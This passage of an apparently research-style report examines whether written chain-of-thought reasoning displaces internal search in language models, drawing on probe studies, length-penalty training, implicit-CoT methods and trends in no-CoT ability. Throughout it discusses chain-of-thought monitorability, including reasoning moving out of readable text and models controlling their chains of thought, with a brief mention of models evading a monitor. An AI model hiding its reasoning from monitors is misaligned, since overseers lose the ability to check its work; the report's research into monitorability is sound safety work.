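Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for foresight during written reasoning. Their method, Tele-Lens, takes the activations *H* at one token and one layer, passes them through a small trained adapter, and uses the model's own output layer to turn the result into a prediction:

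$$\tilde{H} = \text{GeLU}\big((H + E_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(\tilde{H}L)$$

*E*<sub>δ</sub> specifies how many tokens ahead the adapter should predict. *A* and *B* are the adapter's learned matrices, GeLU is a standard activation function, and *L* is the model's unchanged output layer. *P* gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has already planned its later steps in a form the adapter can read, *P* should be high for the tokens the model later writes. Variants of the adapter predicted the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

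The researchers used 12 tasks and two models, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. They expected the smaller model to show roughly the upper limit of internal planning, because its reasoning was shorter and more decisive.

Both models looked only a short way ahead. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined for tokens further ahead. The adapters could rarely predict how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where its length simply grew with the length of the input.

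The clearest result came from the parity task, where the model has to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times. The model works through the digits one by one. With one digit left, the adapter gave the right answer a probability of only 0.51, no better than chance. After the model counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The last digit was already in the prompt, so looking one step ahead would have been enough to get the answer.

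On questions that mostly required knowledge, the adapter could often predict the answer early, as the probes in *Reasoning Theater* did. But this early prediction was usually less accurate than the answer the model gave when made to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore describe it as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a worked-out plan.

The parity result is the best direct evidence here for the substitution view. When the model computes parity in written steps, its activations don't seem to compute any later steps in advance. But computing ahead wouldn't help on parity, because the model is about to count the next digit anyway and there are no dead ends to avoid.

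The method could also miss short searches. Suppose a model compares three possible next steps in its activations and then writes the best one. The adapter learns to predict only the text that the model writes, so it would miss the two rejected steps, and the model would appear to look just one step ahead. The results are therefore evidence against long internal plans, which the limited depth of a forward pass already made unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against the brief comparisons that could guide a written search. The adapter may also have failed to detect plans that were present in the activations.

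### The missing comparison

Studies of Leela and of language models suggest that internal look-ahead can exist alongside search or reasoning outside a single forward pass, but they don't show how much stronger it would have been otherwise. In the toy model from earlier, the best total amount of search is about 23 units. If written search supplies 15, the best amount of internal search is about 8. Someone who examined the activations would find those 8 units and could correctly report that the two kinds of search coexist, but would have no way of knowing that written search had displaced the other 15.

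Only Leela has an external search, but comparing it with the Sokoban agents does not show whether external search changes what a network learns internally. They also play different games, have different architectures and learned from different signals. Leela's network could copy the results of a strong search, while the Sokoban agents had to discover planning through trial and error. Any of these factors could explain a difference in their internal search.

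Comparing a reasoning model with its own base model would be more informative. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* comes close, but its two models differ in size, generation and training. The 7-billion-parameter model was more predictable on structured tasks such as parity. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened its planning, but its next tokens may also have been easier to guess, because its reasoning on these problems was about a tenth as long as Qwen3-32B's and followed regular patterns. Applying the same adapters to the same text before and after training would help to separate these explanations.

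Even a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show what would have happened if training had continued without written reasoning. Measuring how much written reasoning displaces internal search would take two copies of one model, trained on the same problems, with only one allowed to write. Researchers could then alter candidates inside each copy, as Cruz did with Leela, and see which copy's choices depended more on internal comparison. The problems would need careful selection, because on hard ones the silent copy would rarely succeed and so would get little reward to learn from, as happened with the longer star graphs. It could then end up with less internal search than the copy that writes, even if writing had displaced a great deal.

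## Does a limit on tokens reward planning inside the network?

The earlier toy model, in which written search displaces internal search, assumes no penalty for writing tokens. On the token-cost view there is a penalty, and a second toy model, also this report's own illustration, shows what it changes.

Suppose a task takes *S* search steps. The model does *i* of them in its activations and writes out the rest, at *m* tokens per step, and each token lowers the reward by *L*. If a correct answer is worth *V*, the reward is

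$$R = V - L\,m\,(S - i).$$

Each step the model does internally instead of in writing raises its reward by *L* × *m*. With *L* = 0.0001 and *m* = 20, that is 0.002. Writing out all of a 200-step search incurs a penalty of 0.4, and doing 50 of the steps internally reduces the penalty to 0.3, a gain of 0.1. If there is no penalty on tokens, the gain is zero however many steps the model does internally. Plain training on final answers is close to that case, since, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer earns the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000.

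In the earlier model, the reward for internal search shrank as written search improved. Here the gain stays at 0.002 per step, but it must still exceed the penalty for an internal step, which the earlier model set at 0.01 per unit of search. If a unit is one step, replacing a written step with an internal one saves 0.002 but adds a penalty of 0.01, so the AI model should keep writing unless the penalty per token exceeds 0.0005. The calculation changes when written and internal search are complements. An internal step that rules out a branch before the AI model has written ten steps along it saves 0.02, which is twice the penalty for that step.

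### Costs that exist without a penalty

Long reasoning can lower reward even without a penalty on length, because any step can go wrong. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and a single error makes the answer wrong, a 1,000-step chain succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step chain succeeds 61% of the time.

This favours internal search only if internal steps are more reliable than written ones. If the model still has to do the other 500 steps in its activations, and each also succeeds 99.9% of the time, the success rate is back to 37%. Written steps have the advantage that the model can reread them. If it corrects half its errors, the full 1,000 steps succeed 61% of the time, and halving the chain adds 17 percentage points instead of 24.

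A hard limit on length affects only some problems. At 20 tokens per step, DeepSeek's first cap of 32,768 tokens leaves room for about 1,640 steps. A model that needs 1,000 steps can write them all, but one that needs 2,000 gets no reward unless it saves about 360 of them. Tighter caps affect more problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) capped responses at 4,096 tokens, or about 200 such steps, and found that reinforcement learning made the models' reasoning more efficient even without a length penalty. The cap may have contributed.

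Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, affects a model's weights only if developers build it into training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, lists time or token limits as one way reinforcement learning could make a chain of thought less informative, because such limits give models an incentive to reason less.

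Long chains also make it harder for training to credit the steps that mattered. DeepSeek's algorithm gives every token in an output the same advantage, and the standard formula divides each token's contribution by the output's length, so a decisive token in a 10,000-token chain gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a 1,000-token chain. Models therefore learn long written searches more slowly, but this doesn't directly favor internal search, because training can credit an internal comparison only through the tokens that follow it.

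### How developers put a price on tokens

Developers can also add *L* to the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes token budgets, fixed penalties, and penalties that are larger on easy problems than on hard ones. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers another method, in which the prompt includes a target length and the reward depends partly on meeting it.

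A test in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used almost exactly the reward in the toy model:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda \times \text{length}, \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers applied this reward to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. After 50 training steps, its average response on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%.

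The formula implies that the average reward on these problems still rose, from 0.147 to 0.209, because the model gained more reward by using fewer tokens than it lost by answering fewer problems correctly. A model that moved the missing steps into its activations and kept its accuracy would have scored 0.392. So there was a large reward for internal computation, but the model did not learn to do it. However, the model was tiny, the run was short and the penalty per token was 50 times as large as in the toy model.

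Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave no reward to any output over a fixed length, such as 4,000 tokens. With ordinary training, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept falling. At the start, all 16 outputs earned no reward on nearly half of the problems, and a limit on the size of updates was suppressing rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. The researchers loosened that limit, normalised rewards across the whole batch, and skipped problems on which all the outputs earned the same reward. The model then regained its accuracy with over 70% fewer tokens.

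Other results are just as mixed. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), however, a length penalty improved accuracy and efficiency on a yes-or-no task about stories.

The displacement argument depends partly on which kind of problem a penalty applies to. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a length penalty that applies only when all eight responses to a question are right. Responses up to the median length lose nothing, the longest loses a full point, and those in between lose a proportionate amount. If the median is 700 tokens and the longest response has 1,000, a response of 850 tokens loses half a point. Because the penalty depends on relative length, the longest response still loses a full point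 after responses have become shorter overall.

Under DeepSeek's formula, even a tiny fixed penalty has a strong effect on such questions. Suppose all 16 outputs are right, eight with 1,000 tokens and eight with 2,000. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero. With *L* = 0.0001, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages are the same if *L* is a hundred times smaller.

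Written reasoning should displace internal search most on problems that a model always solves in writing. Every output on those problems is correct, so under a length penalty the reward varies only with length. The penalty therefore restores a reward for internal search on the same problems where, under the substitution view, it should disappear.

### Three ways to save tokens

A model can collect that reward without any internal search. The toy model's cost term, *L* × *m* × (*S* − *i*), falls if the model writes fewer steps, uses fewer tokens per step or does more steps internally. In the Countdown puzzle with 2, 5, 6 and 8 and a target of 38, these might look as follows:

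| Way to save tokens | What the model might write | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping redundant text | The same search, without the final check that it used every number | *S* falls |
| Writing more densely | 5×8−2: no 6. 6×8=48, −10, 5×2. | *m* falls |
| Computing more inside | 6 × 8 − 5 × 2 = 38 | *i* rises |

Of the three ways to save tokens, only computing more inside the network supports the token-cost view. Each saved token adds *L* to the reward however it is saved, so training will tend to reinforce whichever way the model finds first. Denser writing also reduces the reward for each internal step. If *m* falls from 20 to 10, that reward falls from 0.002 to 0.001.

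A model can also save tokens by doing less of the task and accepting more mistakes, as Llama probably did. The short answer in the last row could come from a heuristic of starting with 6 × 8, without any internal search.

### What models give up when their reasoning shrinks

Some of the saving clearly comes from cutting text that did little to help the model reach the answer. The method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that raise it least. It cut reasoning length by 64.3% on average and improved accuracy by 5.7% relative to the original model. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that many written steps are decorative.

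A written step may be decorative because the model already has its result in the activations. Deleting that step removes the record of an internal computation but doesn't make the model do more computation internally. A model can also delete only so much reasoning before it loses accuracy, since *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that the accuracy of two Qwen3 models rose steadily with the length of reasoning allowed.

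The forum post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. The output eventually shrank to about 15% of its original length, and accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition held up in the runs the researchers checked.

They then asked the model to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained just one. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had gone paragraph by paragraph and missed the mistake. It chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed a decision about the whole task as well as the wording of individual steps. The model went back to the careful method when prompted to.

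In a second test, the model had to move one function out of a piece of code and return the complete result. The penalised model often left out later functions that needed no changes. But when the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need editing, the model included it. A judge model found no decision to omit code in the chain of thought. Qwen must have distinguished copying from editing in its activations, but it could have done so with a simple heuristic.

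Anwar and colleagues measured the effects on a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Their penalty reduced its median chain of thought on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 681 tokens to 230. A judge model rated how easily a person could follow each chain and whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

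The researchers call the loss of accuracy slight. That is fair for GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3%, but not for competition mathematics, where it fell from 77.9% to 58.8%. The compressed model evidently did not replace everything it had stopped writing with equally good computation inside the network.

Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The frequency of these passages was 29.0% before compression and 26.4% in the third of the text that remained, a difference within the margin of error. So compression removed important and unimportant passages at about the same rate. If it had removed only redundant text, the important passages would have become much more common.

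The model may have stopped doing the work in those important passages, or done some of it silently. A further round of training helps a little to distinguish these possibilities. It rewarded each chain for making its own answer more probable than the other chains for the same question did. This recovered 56.3% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the token savings, and accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 58.8% to 64.2%. If the model had been doing all of this work silently, writing more of it down should not have improved its accuracy, so at least some of the missing reasoning had probably not been happening.

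A better test would look for the missing steps in the activations. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for intermediate results this way in multi-step arithmetic problems, using models that had not been trained to shorten their reasoning. The models had not computed the answer by the end of the prompt, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote. Repeating this measurement before and after training with a length penalty would show whether the intermediate results start to appear earlier.

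### Removing the written steps one by one

Networks can learn to do written steps internally if researchers guide them through it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models on problems with the working included. They then deleted a few tokens from the start of the working, trained the model on what was left, and repeated this until it had to give the answer straight away. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models that wrote out their steps and of models that trained only on answers:

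| Model and task | Writes its steps | Steps removed gradually | Trained only on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, multiplying two nine-digit numbers | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 68% | 51% | 38% |

The multiplication result is remarkable for a model with 117 million parameters, since the written working takes 246 tokens. The benefit was smaller on word problems, where it almost disappeared for Phi-3. Models did worse when the researchers removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all of the working internally for 11-digit numbers, but it still got over 70% right when it wrote out part of the working, and it was four times as fast as when it wrote out everything.

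Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, confirmed that the computation had moved inside the network. They examined a two-layer network that had learned four-digit multiplication by Deng's method. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the products it needs for each digit of the answer. A probe could also read the running total from the activations. Neither shorter wording nor the deletion of redundant text can explain this computation. But multiplication follows a fixed procedure with no candidates to compare, so it isn't search.

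When Bai and colleagues trained the same network on answers alone, it got less than 1% of problems right, and so did a network with 12 layers. These networks learned the digits at either end of the answer but not the middle ones. The small network reached perfect accuracy, without any written working, when it was also trained to predict the running total. Two layers were therefore enough for the procedure, but gradient descent did not find it from the answers alone.

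Bai and colleagues attribute models' difficulty with multiplication to the dependence of each middle digit on many distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this and attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line. A model with 321 parameters can multiply when the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid. If this explanation is right, such failures may reflect how the problem is laid out more than internal computation in general.

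*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why skipped steps are hard to learn. It studies parity problems, in which the answer depends on every one of a hidden set of inputs. A model that writes its steps combines two values at a time. If it skips a level of steps, it has to learn how four values jointly determine the result, and no smaller group of them carries any information about it. For a simplified transformer with one attention layer, the number of training examples needed grows with the square of the context length for two values and with its sixth power for four. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a context of ten values would need 100 examples to learn the two-value step and a million to learn the four-value step.

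The barrier is much lower where the model can use an association, such as going straight from the Louvre to Europe without working through Paris and France. Training each hidden step to match the corresponding written one also helps, and Li and colleagues report accuracy comparable to written reasoning at 54.4 times the speed. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds supervision for each hidden step to make training more stable. But *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026) still described hidden reasoning as less accurate overall than written reasoning.

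All the successful methods here give the network the correct intermediate results during training, whereas a length penalty gives it only a slightly higher reward for leaving them out.

### A larger model or a longer chain

Developers can also use less written reasoning and more internal computation by choosing a bigger model. For *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI trained a series of models of increasing depth and width, the largest with 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. Then it ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that had reached the same capability.

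In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly. It was also easier to monitor, meaning that another model could better predict properties of its behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. But the smaller model needs more total computation to reach the same capability, or loses a little capability if the computation budget is fixed. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax.

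We would expect this if larger models do more of the work in their activations, which OpenAI suggests as a reason for the comparison. But it is weak evidence of internal search, because larger models also know more and have better heuristics, and a longer chain gives the monitor more to read. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was far from the trend.

The trade-off shows that pressure to use fewer tokens can also come from outside gradient descent. A company that wants fast answers can deploy a large model at a low effort setting, whatever the reward was during training. A smaller share of the work then appears in text, but the network has learned nothing new.

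### Could more reinforcement learning find hidden search?

A length penalty might reward planning inside the network because it can work a little like Deng's gradual schedule. Suppose a model usually writes 100 steps but sometimes leaves one out and still gets the right answer. The shorter output gets a higher reward, so training makes the omission more common, and the model can then begin to leave out another. It never has to learn a complete internal search all at once, which was the obstacle for the models trained directly on long star graphs.

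Pretraining already gives models some look-ahead, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that they often run several lines of reasoning in parallel in their activations while writing a chain of thought. If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model already does occasionally, as it does with backtracking, it could amplify these behaviours. Longer training gives a small reward for saving tokens more time to have an effect, and longer tasks contain more steps to save. Once a model has dropped its redundant text, it can save more tokens only by writing more densely, doing more of the reasoning internally or giving up accuracy.

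However, training can reinforce leaving out a step only if the model sometimes gets the right answer without it. If the model can only guess without the step, leaving it out usually loses a whole point to save 0.002. Multiplication and parity show there may be no gradual path from guessing to a working procedure, even when the procedure would fit in the network.

OpenAI's evidence is mildly reassuring. During two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warns that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs could turn out differently. A monitor that predicts behaviour well might also not detect a small increase in look-ahead between written steps.

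A limit on tokens seems most likely to strengthen internal search that looks only one or two moves ahead. Models can already do this on some problems, and it can save them from writing out a whole branch of the search. The lack of intermediate results mainly makes long hidden procedures hard to learn.

A model that got better at planning inside the network would make fewer false starts and so turn back less often. Models penalised for length do turn back less. *side effects of length penalty in rl* cites earlier work in which the average number of backtracks per answer fell from 19.14 to 6.39. Much of that drop came from the answers being shorter, but in the post's own training runs the word "wait" also became rarer per token. However, a model that had only stopped checking its work would show the same decline, and the spelling test shows that penalised models do check less.

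## Has reasoning without written steps weakened as models learned to reason in text?

In measurements so far, models have kept getting better at solving problems when they must answer immediately, without written reasoning (no-CoT), though this ability has probably grown more slowly than their ability with written reasoning. If written reasoning takes over work that a model would otherwise do in its activations, one might expect no-CoT ability to decline, or at least to improve more slowly. But pretraining may explain much of both the growth and its slower pace, so they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than they first appear.

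### Measuring what a model can do without writing

No single benchmark covers the range from GPT-2 to current models, because weak models get almost nothing right on hard tests and strong ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. The no-CoT time horizon puts them all on one scale. It is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time when it may not write any reasoning. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, record whether the model gets it right, and fit a logistic curve such as

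$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of three minutes and *β* = 1, a model gets 75% of one-minute tasks right, 50% of three-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

A test of this question has to rule out all written working. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models which skip their thinking block do as well as usual, or better, if they get enough attempts at each problem. But they still write out a solution, which serves as a chain of thought. A stricter test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off the reasoning before its first step. Models then got about 20% of school-level problems right in languages such as French and Chinese. Larger models did better, but the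 ability to solve problems without written steps was largely undetectable on competition problems. The paper concludes that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That conclusion is too strong, because models got about 80% of even these school-level problems wrong without written reasoning.

On problems whose answers a model hasn't memorised, its score without a chain of thought is a lower bound on its internal reasoning ability. A wrong answer may mean that the model can't do the computation, or only that the prompt failed to trigger it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's chain of thought and sorted them by whether copying them into a direct prompt produced the right answer. They then rotated the direct prompt's last activations towards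 the successful ones. Across 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for an ordinary chain of thought. The gain probably overstates what the model could have done alone, because they built a separate direction for each question from states they knew led to the right answer, and the model still wrote a short output.

The score also leaves out any look-ahead that happens while a model writes, because a no-CoT test covers only the few forward passes that produce the answer. Reasoning models get little practice at answering immediately, so training could lower their scores without weakening the network's internal computation.

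None of this establishes that the models search internally. A person needs minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers, but the two-layer network that Bai and colleagues examined did it by a fixed procedure, without comparing candidates. A high score could equally come from recall or good heuristics. On tasks that do require search or long chains of dependent steps, scores without a chain of thought can be very low. *Let Me Think!* (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a graph problem with short and long routes. The models did very well with a long chain of thought and only trivially well without one.

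In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models an even simpler task. The prompt listed a series of rotations of an object, with a table of what each rotation did to each of 60 possible orientations, and the model had to name the final orientation. Someone with the table could work out four rotations in four look-ups. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of these problems with its full chain of thought. Without one, no model scored above 3% at any length tested, and guessing would score 1.7%. A horizon averaged over many benchmarks hides gaps of this kind.

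### Slower growth inside than outside

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on easy mathematics problems without chain of thought, and that the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

In June 2026, Ward and colleagues reported a much broader measurement, covering 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 benchmarks. Their logistic fit put GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes, which corresponds to a task on which o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, writes about 1,500 tokens. They estimated that the horizon doubles every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. At that rate, the horizon would have been roughly a second and a half seven years earlier, about when OpenAI released GPT-2.

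At the 20 tokens per step used in the earlier toy model, 1,500 tokens would be 75 written steps. GPT-5.5 may need fewer steps in its activations, because some of o3-mini's text may not have helped it reach the answer, and GPT-5.5 may recall some results and compute others in parallel.

The horizon for agentic software tasks, on which models do write out their reasoning, has doubled every 182 days. Over three years, the two rates lead to very different growth:

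| Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|
| 182 days (agentic software tasks, with writing) | 65 times |
| 373 days (no-CoT, central estimate) | 8 times |
| 167 days (no-CoT, fast end of the interval) | 94 times |
| 691 days (no-CoT, slow end of the interval) | 3 times |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to externalised reasoning, which they say produced most of the gains since GPT-4. The central estimates support this explanation, but the interval for no-CoT growth includes 182 days, so the data do not rule out equal rates. The tasks also differ. A software agent can run its code and read the error messages, and some of its progress must come from learning to use that feedback.

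Their trend ends with GPT-5.5, and newer models seem to do more reasoning without writing it down. According to the post *astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra is much better than Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at completing tasks without any chain of thought. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) used a custom tool to get frontier models, whose reasoning is normally hidden, to write it out. The paper found that Astra settles on a correct approach earlier, works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. This text could be a rationalisation, although on open models it matched the performance of their own reasoning. If the paper is right, Astra does more of the easy steps internally despite being trained heavily to reason in text.

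### Perplexity and the base model

A possible cause of these gains comes before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token of existing text, and perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen. Developers usually quote the logarithm:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

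OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities on the company's internal code. The last two columns below follow from them, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

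These differences look small, but they compound. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 20 tokens about 20 times as probable.

Perplexity is closely related to no-CoT ability, because the model has to predict each token of the test text without first writing anything of its own. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, though it drastically increases what models can do. Pretraining therefore rewards whatever a network can work out in its activations, whether or not developers later teach the model to reason in text.

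The most direct evidence on what drives no-CoT ability comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), which examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers tracked two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, no-CoT capability and controllability (how well a model can change what it writes in its chain of thought).

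Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase controllability. If this division holds, the growth in silent reasoning comes mostly from better base models and architectures, and reinforcement learning mainly affects what models do with their text. A model with more control over its text could leave out rejected candidates without doing more internal search. Control is not the same as concealment, though, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

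The result on architecture seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier statement, reported in *astra is hard to monitor*, that architectural changes, including recurrent depth (running some layers repeatedly), did not cause Astra's decline in monitorability. The two can both be true, since a change might help no-CoT reasoning without being the main reason for Astra's decline. Architecture and lower perplexity are also hard to separate as causes, because a better architecture can lower perplexity.

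draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post of 5 December, compiles evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT abilities of the models that developers later build from it. The post concludes that improving perplexity reliably increases those abilities, and it calls on all frontier companies to publish the relationship, as OpenAI has done. The conclusion is plausible, but a correlation across successive models can't establish it alone. Newer models usually have better data and more reinforcement learning as well as lower perplexity.

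Models with lower perplexity also do better with written reasoning, so the link between perplexity and no-CoT ability does not mean that work is moving out of the text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Pretraining loss, which is log-perplexity, predicted how well the models performed after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. He and colleagues found a comparable pattern across four open reasoning models of different sizes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the models scored between 13% and 33% when filler replaced their reasoning, and the largest model scored highest. Their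 own reasoning added between 52 and 60 percentage points at every size, so it helped the larger models about as much as the smaller ones.

### What the trend can say about reinforcement learning

Slower progress in internal reasoning than in written reasoning would fit the substitution view, but it would also occur if written reasoning added a new source of progress without affecting internal reasoning. Displacement means that a model reasons less internally than it would have without room to write, and the speed of its written progress doesn't show whether that has happened.

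OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest a simpler explanation for the slow growth in no-CoT ability. The graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If base models barely improved for most of the time that reasoning models have existed, no-CoT ability would have grown slowly whether or not written reasoning displaced it. The same explanation predicts faster growth in 2026, which is consistent with Astra's improvement.

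The graph may not be reliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens hold more text, each is harder to predict, which could hide progress. thezvi also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. OpenAI acknowledges that it used little held-out data.

If the graph is roughly right, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predict text about equally well. But only GPT-5.2 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. If GPT-5.2 were worse at reasoning without written steps, that would suggest written reasoning had displaced silent reasoning. If it were clearly better, the improvement would be hard to attribute to better text prediction and would suggest that later training can improve silent reasoning too. Neither result would be conclusive,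 because the models also differ in size, data and much else.

Models have kept getting better at answering without written reasoning, which is evidence against any strong version of the substitution view, in which silent reasoning fades once a model can reason in writing. A weaker version is still possible, because pretraining could be adding internal reasoning faster than reinforcement learning removes it. The improvement is also only weak evidence for the token-cost view, since a better base model would raise no-CoT scores even if reinforcement learning did not reward planning inside the network at all.

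### One base model, trained with and without room to write

To separate these effects, researchers would need to hold the base model fixed. They would also need to add the original model to the two-copy comparison described earlier, in which one copy can write and the other can't. All three should first get the same brief practice at answering immediately, so that the writing copy doesn't fail just because the format is unfamiliar. They should then answer the same new problems without writing.

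| Writing copy's no-CoT score | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Below the original model's | Training in text eroded internal reasoning |
| Above the original's, below the silent copy's | Writing removed part of the reward for internal reasoning |
| Level with the silent copy's, or higher | Writing displaced nothing, or even helped |

The problems must be ones on which the silent copy can improve. The scores would measure internal reasoning in general, and search may be only part of that.

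Several studies contain parts of this design. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to read several candidate answers to a problem and produce a final one. One version could reason in writing first, while another had to answer directly and did only slightly worse. The version that could write out its reasoning soon stopped doing so, and often just repeated the template from its instructions. Written reasoning therefore evidently displaced little unwritten reasoning here. With the candidates already in the prompt, the model could have compared them in its activations, or it might have relied on a heuristic such as picking the most common answer.

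The chess models of Shen and colleagues come closer to real search. The researchers trained two sets of models from the same base models and on the same puzzles. One set learned only the winning moves, while the other learned to write out a tree of possible continuations, branch by branch, before choosing the best. Training on moves alone improved first-attempt accuracy at every model size. Among the larger models, those that wrote out the tree were more likely to find a solution within 16 attempts, especially on harder puzzles. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to the models that wrote out the tree, so the comparison does not cover reinforcement learning, which is the stage the displacement argument is about.

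He and colleagues tested whether models trained to write out their steps could still solve problems without them. They trained small transformers from scratch on parity problems. Four-layer networks that wrote the running result after each input solved every length from 8 to 256. When filler replaced those results, their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Yet networks of the same depth that learned to answer without writing reached at least 99.7% accuracy in 15 of 18 runs. On the rotation task, four-layer networks trained without writing could track about 30 rotations, while those trained to write were at chance without their text, even on sequences of eight.

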